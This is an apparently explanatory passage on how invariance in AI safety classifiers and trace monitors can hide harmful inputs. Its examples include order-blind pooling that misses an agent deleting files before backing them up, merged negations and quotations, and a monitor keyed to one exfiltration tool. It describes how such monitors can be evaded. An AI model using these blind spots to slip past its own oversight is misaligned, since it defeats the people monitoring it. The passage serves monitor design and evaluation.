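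The result for length is consistent with the failures on very long prompts to Gemini. The reasoning traces averaged a few hundred tokens, so no part of them was diluted by hundreds of thousands of other tokens. At that ordinary length, wording and content appear to be a larger problem than length, so pooling has less to correct.

The paper's own detector, also called SIFT, was trained to perform well under every alteration at once. It changed its verdict on 8% of paraphrased traces, compared with 29% for a probe on the final layer's activations. Removing one of its two invariance penalties raised its average flip rate over all the alterations from 10% to 21%. However, the same kinds of alteration appeared in training and testing, so these were seen conditions. SIFT also declined to judge about half of the traces.

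SIFT's AUROC was 0.71 on reasoning tasks from a new subject area, and one of the detectors without invariance training scored 0.72. Some caution about the paper is warranted because its headline claim, that random variation between training runs causes over 80% of the instability, fits only one of the six detectors in its own results. For the other five, the share is 27 to 30%.

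## When invariance makes a classifier worse

A stable verdict helps only if the change to the input doesn't change the correct label. For example, consistency training led LLaMA Guard 8B to flag a piece of ordinary security advice because a filter had accepted it as a paraphrase of a harmful answer. Built-in invariance can cause the same kind of error, and in that case further training can't fix it.

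### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) classifies how a model's symmetry can relate to that of its task. Let x be an input that occurs in practice, y(x) its correct label, and g a transformation that the classifier ignores.

| Type | Condition | Digit turned upside down | Safety example |
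|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | gx also occurs, and y(gx) = y(x) | 0 | Swapping two unrelated file reads in a trace |
| Incorrect | gx also occurs, but y(gx) ≠ y(x) | 6 | Swapping a backup and a deletion of the same files |
| Extrinsic | gx never occurs | 4 | Writing a server's name in lower case when it only ever appears in capitals |

Whether invariance is correct or incorrect depends on the input as well as the transformation. Invariance to swapping two steps can be correct for one trace and incorrect for another, so a designer can't approve invariance to reordering in general.

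Extrinsic equivariance can remove an easy clue, even though it never forces a wrong label on an input that occurs. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that it can also help. A company might name its production servers in capitals with odd numbers (DB7) and its test servers in lower case with even numbers (db4). Deleting a database is harmful only on a production server. An ordinary classifier can use the capitals, while one that ignores case has to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones.

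Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a simulated robot, which had to push one object to the left and another to the right. One network treated mirror images as equivalent, so it could tell the two sides apart only by their shades of gray, which were odd-numbered on the left and even-numbered on the right. This network succeeded in 71.5% of attempts, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

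The theory assumes that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, but an unseen condition often produces an input gx that never occurred before, so extrinsic invariance is a guess about its label. If the company starts writing production names in lower case, a classifier that ignores case still treats db7 and DB7 as the same name. If the company instead gives the name db7 to a test copy of DB7, that invariance is incorrect.

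### The smallest possible error

Take one orbit, and let q be the share of its traffic that is harmful. An invariant classifier has to give the whole orbit one verdict. If the verdict is "harmful", it is wrong on a share 1 − q, and if it is "harmless", it is wrong on a share q. The classifier therefore errs on at least min(q, 1 − q) of the orbit. Let P(O) be the share of all traffic that falls in orbit O. Adding up the orbits gives

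error ≥ Σ P(O) · min(q_O, 1 − q_O)

Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and show that a sufficiently flexible invariant model can reach the limit. If 4% of traffic falls in orbits where q is 0.3, and every other orbit has a single label, the error is at least 1.2%. A larger model or a different threshold can't bring the error below that.

One test of this limit used printed digits and a network that ignores quarter turns and reflections. If an upside-down 9 is identical to a 6, the network can't tell them apart and must misclassify half of the sixes and nines. These make up a fifth of the digits, so the predicted error is at least 10%. The measured error was 7.5%, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. It was below the predicted minimum probably because an upside-down 9 isn't exactly a 6 in some fonts, so the network can sometimes distinguish them. Even so, its accuracy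 on sixes was only 63%, compared with 95% for the ordinary network.

The formula weights a miss and a false alarm equally. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, "harmful" is the better verdict for an orbit whenever 10q exceeds 1 − q, that is, when q is above about 9%.

Average error is also a poor measure of how well a classifier stops attackers. In an orbit where 1% of the traffic is harmful, the single verdict with the fewest errors is "harmless". It is wrong only 1% of the time, but it lets through everyone who sends the harmful version. Exact invariance stops an attacker from gaining by trying many versions of a request only if the classifier flags the request's orbit as harmful.

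### The order of steps in a trace

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space and keep a copy of the project files. In one trace, the agent backs up the files and then deletes the originals. In the other, it deletes the files and then backs up an empty folder. Both traces contain the same two steps, but only the second trace destroys the user's work.

A monitor that scores each step separately and pools the scores can't distinguish these traces. If the backup scores −1 and the deletion scores 2, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 2 in either order. A set network has the same problem, since it ignores order by design.

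If the backup comes first in 950 of 1,000 such traces and the deletion comes first in the other 50, the monitor can either flag none and miss all 50 harmful traces, or flag all and raise 950 false alarms. Flagging none gives the smallest possible error, 5%, which matches the formula.

Scoring pairs of neighbouring steps helps with these two traces but not in general. Suppose the agent lists the folder's contents before, between and after the two steps. Both orders then contain the same four neighbouring pairs: list then back up, back up then list, list then delete, and delete then list. To tell the orders apart, the monitor would have to score every pair of an earlier and a later step, or 1,225 pairs in a trace of 50 steps.

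A probe that pools token scores from a language model may avoid the problem if the model processes the whole trace in order. The activations at the deletion can then reflect whether a backup came first. This dependence on earlier text weakens pooling's guarantee of invariance to order, but it preserves information that the monitor needs.

A designer can also build in a smaller symmetry, using a dependency graph like the one Pei and colleagues built for computer code. The graph would fix the order of the backup and the deletion, because both involve the same files. But if the graph misses this dependency because the backup step refers to the folder by another name, the monitor will again treat the two traces as equivalent.

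### Negation, quotation and speaker

The same error can arise within a single message. Each row below gives two inputs with different labels and a simplification that would make them look the same to a classifier.

| What changes | Harmful version | Harmless version | Simplification that merges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Send the customer list to this address." | "Do not send the customer list to this address." | Dropping short, common words |
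| Quotation | A user threatens a neighbour | A user pastes a threat from a neighbour and asks whether to call the police | Judging only the most alarming passage |
| Speaker | An agent reports that it has switched off a company's security logs | A user mentions having switched off the logs on a private test machine | Removing the labels that show who wrote each message |

All three simplifications have sensible uses. Common words carry little information about a text's topic, and padding usually has little effect on a classifier that focuses on the worst passage. Speaker labels differ between log formats, so a developer who wants one standard format might remove them.

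Quotation is the most difficult of the three. If a classifier scores passages separately and takes the maximum, neither padding nor an innocent explanation around a quoted threat can lower the score. But a classifier that always trusted such explanations would be easy to fool, since anyone can put quotation marks around a real request. A classifier needs to respond to what the user is asking for and ignore the quotation marks themselves. No fixed pooling rule can separate the two unless the passage scores already do.

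### When the task is symmetric but the data are not

A property that never changes the label can still help predict it. Suppose attacks make up 1% of short messages to a chatbot and 30% of long ones. If a message contains wording that is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless messages, the probability of an attack is about 9% for a short message and 81% for a long one. A classifier that has to ignore length can't use this difference.

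*To Augment or Not to Augment?* uses the term "distributional symmetry breaking" for cases where x and gx have the same correct label but one occurs more often than the other. For example, photographs show baseballs in every orientation but usually show coffee mugs upright. Sometimes one version is more common only because of a convention, such as one set by the software that prepared the data.

The paper measures the imbalance with a two-sample test, which applies a random transformation to every item in one half of a dataset and trains a small network to tell the halves apart. The network's accuracy on new items is 50% if the data are fully symmetric. The maximum accuracy for a group of |G| transformations is 1 − 1/(2|G|), because a random transformation leaves one item in |G| unchanged. The maximum is 87.5% for four quarter turns. It would be 91.7% for a list of three tools that always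 appears in the same order, because three tools have six possible orders.

The test showed strong preferred orientations in handwritten digits and in ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects. The table shows the test results, followed by the accuracy of ordinary networks the researchers trained to recognize the digits or objects.

| | MNIST digits | ModelNet40 objects |
|---|---|---|
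| Two-sample test | 86.9% | 93.9% |
| Trained without rotations, tested on ordinary data | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Trained with rotations, tested on ordinary data | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Trained without rotations, tested on rotated data | 40.7% | 16.9% |
| Trained with rotations, tested on rotated data | 97.6% | 62.4% |

Ignoring orientation lowered accuracy on unrotated ModelNet40 objects by 16 points. An equivariant network scored 60.1% on them, no better than a network trained with augmentation. A developer who tested only on these objects would have chosen the network that used orientation, which was nearly useless once the objects were rotated.

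A strong imbalance doesn't always mean that invariance will worsen predictions. The two-sample test gave 98.3% for QM9, a collection of small molecules, but augmentation improved or barely changed the predictions of most molecular properties. On QM7b, a smaller collection of molecules, augmentation roughly halved the error in predicting one property, even for molecules in their original orientations.

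A second test, which predicts the label from the orientation alone, helps explain the difference. For ModelNet40, its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. For the molecules, the original orientations predicted the label hardly better than random ones. The paper also suggests that small pieces of a molecule matter more than the whole and have weaker preferred orientations. The two-sample test gave only 65.9% for such pieces from QM9.

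Text can have hidden conventions too. One team trained a language model to generate crystals as written lists of atoms and found that shuffling the lists made the model worse, although the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, a classifier distinguished shuffled lists from the originals with 95% accuracy.

The paper also works out when augmentation helps in linear regression. With n examples, d features, d₀ features that the transformations leave unchanged, and noise of variance σ², the expected errors are

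without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1)

with full augmentation: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1)

For n = 100, d = 50, d₀ = 10 and σ² = 1, augmentation lowers the error from 1.02 to 0.11. These formulas apply only when there are more examples than features. When there are more features than examples, as in a linear probe with 4,000 activations and a few hundred labelled examples, augmentation can raise the error if the invariant features are strongly correlated with the others. However, the theory assumes normally distributed inputs and can't predict the size of the effect. Restricting the linear model to invariant weights gives the same predictions as full augmentation, so the risk applies to both built-in and learned invariance.

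A developer could run both tests on the order of tools or the format of logs. If the format predicts the label, the next step is to find out why. A clue that comes only from how the datasets were assembled, as in Fomin's collection of prompts, disappears when the data source changes, so ignoring it is worth some loss of accuracy on familiar data. The link between length and attacks in the chatbot example is real, but attackers can break it by writing shorter messages.

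### Excessive invariance

Training can also make a classifier ignore changes that nobody meant it to ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a classifier excessively invariant if its output stays the same after a change that alters the correct label.

To look for such cases, they built an image classifier whose computation can run backwards. It keeps all the information in a picture until the last step, where it uses some variables to classify the picture and ignores the rest. They combined the used variables of one picture with the ignored variables of another. The resulting pictures looked like the second one, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. They found the same weakness in a standard network.

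Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss. Once a few features predict the label well, using others reduces the loss very little. If every data theft in a set of training traces involves a tool called upload_file, a monitor can reach a low loss by detecting only that tool. A theft by email would then leave its output unchanged.

Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored variables and penalizes the main network when the second classifier succeeds. This pushes information about the label into the variables that determine the verdict. They prove that this method protects against changed data, but only if the change doesn't make the ignored variables more informative about the label and these variables add no further information when combined with the others.

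*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that defending a classifier against one kind of attack can make it miss changes in meaning. Such defences usually train the classifier to keep its verdict under any small change to the pixels, but changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5.

One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87% of test digits if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to change which digit people saw. The classifier gave 96% of the altered digits their original label, but its labels matched people's judgements of the altered digits on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, they matched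 on 12%. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered images whose correct label had changed.

An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the automatically altered digits that people now read differently from the originals. Five defended networks agreed on between 8% and 27%, though some of the defences were designed for a different kind of change. Agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues gradually strengthened the training in one defence.

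Choosing a better measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself. Text has the same difficulty. A guard model trained to ignore any single-word change would have to treat "You can share the password" and "You can't share the password" alike.

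The defended networks could still score well on ordinary test data because it contained few ambiguous digits that would have exposed the error. Safety benchmarks that consist of clear attacks and clearly innocent messages could hide excessive invariance in the same way.

### Invariance and small adversarial changes

Ignoring one kind of change can make a classifier more sensitive to another. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two gray images of d pixels, one with a white dot (value 1) and one with a black dot (value −1). If both dots are in the same place, an unrestricted linear classifier can use only that pixel and leave a gap of width 2, called the margin, between the classes.

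A linear classifier that ignores shifts has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness. If each weight is 1/√d, which gives the weight vector a length of 1, the white dot scores 1/√d and the black dot −1/√d. The margin shrinks to 2/√d, or about 0.07 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A tiny change spread over the whole image can then reverse the classification. Mean pooling has a similar effect in a long text, where a single harmful token contributes only a tiny share of the score.

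Trained networks showed a similar effect. In the most controlled experiment, Singla and colleagues changed only the padding at the borders of the digit images, which determines how shift-invariant a convolutional network is. As the share of classifications that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% to 98%, the networks became easier to mislead with small changes to the input. Comparisons between larger architectures suggested the same effect, but those networks differed in many other respects.

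Whether shift invariance makes a classifier easier to mislead depends on the data. On one artificial dataset of random patterns, misleading an ordinary network took an average change of 0.113, compared with 0.033 for a shift-invariant one. On a dataset of regular waves, it took a change of 0.129 for the ordinary network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. Every shifted copy of a wave is a combination of two basic patterns, so invariance to shifts adds little variety for the classifier to accommodate.

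In the more recent *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report gains from equivariant designs. They added layers designed for rotations and changes of scale to convolutional networks and tested the networks on small photographs. A network made entirely of rotation-equivariant layers, trained without adversarial examples, was about as robust as an ordinary network trained with them. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the equivariant network classified 60.2% of images correctly under a simple attack and 37.8% under a stronger one, compared with 57.3% and 42.1% for the adversarially trained network.

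Other results in that study are less favourable. The researchers made small adversarial changes to photographs that already had blur, noise or similar damage. At the lowest attack strength, the ordinary network classified 7.3% of them correctly. One equivariant design reached 13.6%, but the other three scored about 3%, including the one that had been the most robust of the partly equivariant designs on undamaged photographs.

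The theory in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* also explains less than its title suggests. It shows that a network can be equally sensitive at every rotated version of an image, but it doesn't limit how sensitive the network is to changes other than rotation, which include most small changes to pixels. The networks may therefore be more robust for some other reason. The experiments also cover only small images and standard attacks.

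Group size may explain some of the conflict with Singla and colleagues. In the dot example, a classifier that has to ignore k positions of the dot has a margin of 2/√k. Four rotations reduce the margin only from 2 to 1, while 784 shifts reduce it to 0.07. Equivariant layers also retain information about orientation until a later step discards it. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because Singla and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more rotation invariance made both ordinary and equivariant networks less robust. The invariance in those experiments came from augmentation, so learned invariance can reduce robustness too.

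These results are a reason to retest a safety classifier's robustness after adding an invariance. They don't predict the outcome of that test, because people writing text can't make the tiny numerical changes used on images.

### When augmentation keeps the wrong label

Learned invariance has the same minimum error if augmentation treats a harmful change as irrelevant. Take the 1,000 traces with a backup and a deletion, of which 50 put the deletion first and are harmful. A developer who believes that order doesn't matter adds a copy of each trace with the two steps swapped and the label unchanged. The training data now look like this:

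| Order of steps | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup first | 50 (all wrong) | 950 | 0.05 |
| Deletion first | 50 | 950 (all wrong) | 0.05 |

The classifier with the lowest log loss scores both orders at 0.05. It could have learned the difference between them from the original data, but augmentation removed that difference. It now gives the same verdicts as a classifier that can't represent order.

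Supporters of learned invariance can reply that this mistake is reversible. If the developer adds 1,000 new, correctly labeled harmful traces with the deletion first, 1,050 of the 2,000 traces in that order are labeled "harmful". The best score for that order rises to about 0.53, while the score for the other order stays at 0.05. With built-in invariance, the same new data would raise the score for both orders to 0.37, and no further examples could make the two scores differ. Once the developer knows about the 950 wrong copies, deleting them takes even less work than adding new traces.

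Learned invariance can also be partial from the start. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point to augmentation methods that can avoid incorrect invariance by choosing different transformations for each class or even each example. A developer could swap only steps that involve different files, and exclude sentences with a negation from automatic rewording. People can also teach the classifier which small changes matter by writing pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but have different labels. Tramèr and colleagues mention this practice as a counterpart to their altered digits.

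Evidence from images suggests this reply has limits. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit classifiers on rotated and shifted pictures to counter excessive invariance. This improved the classifiers' agreement with people, but those also trained to resist large pixel changes still agreed with people less than an undefended network did. Excessive invariance also extended beyond the training range. A network trained to ignore pixel changes of up to 0.2 was worse than an undefended one at detecting changes of meaning that needed 0.3 or more. Useful robustness didn't extend in the same way, since training against changes of up to 0.3 gave very little protection at 0.4.

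The developer also has to find the error before correcting it. The classifier in the table would score perfectly on a test that only checks whether verdicts stay the same, because the test would use the same mistaken swaps. To find the error, the developer needs correctly labelled traces in which the order matters, and under unseen conditions these may not exist until the monitor has missed a real case.
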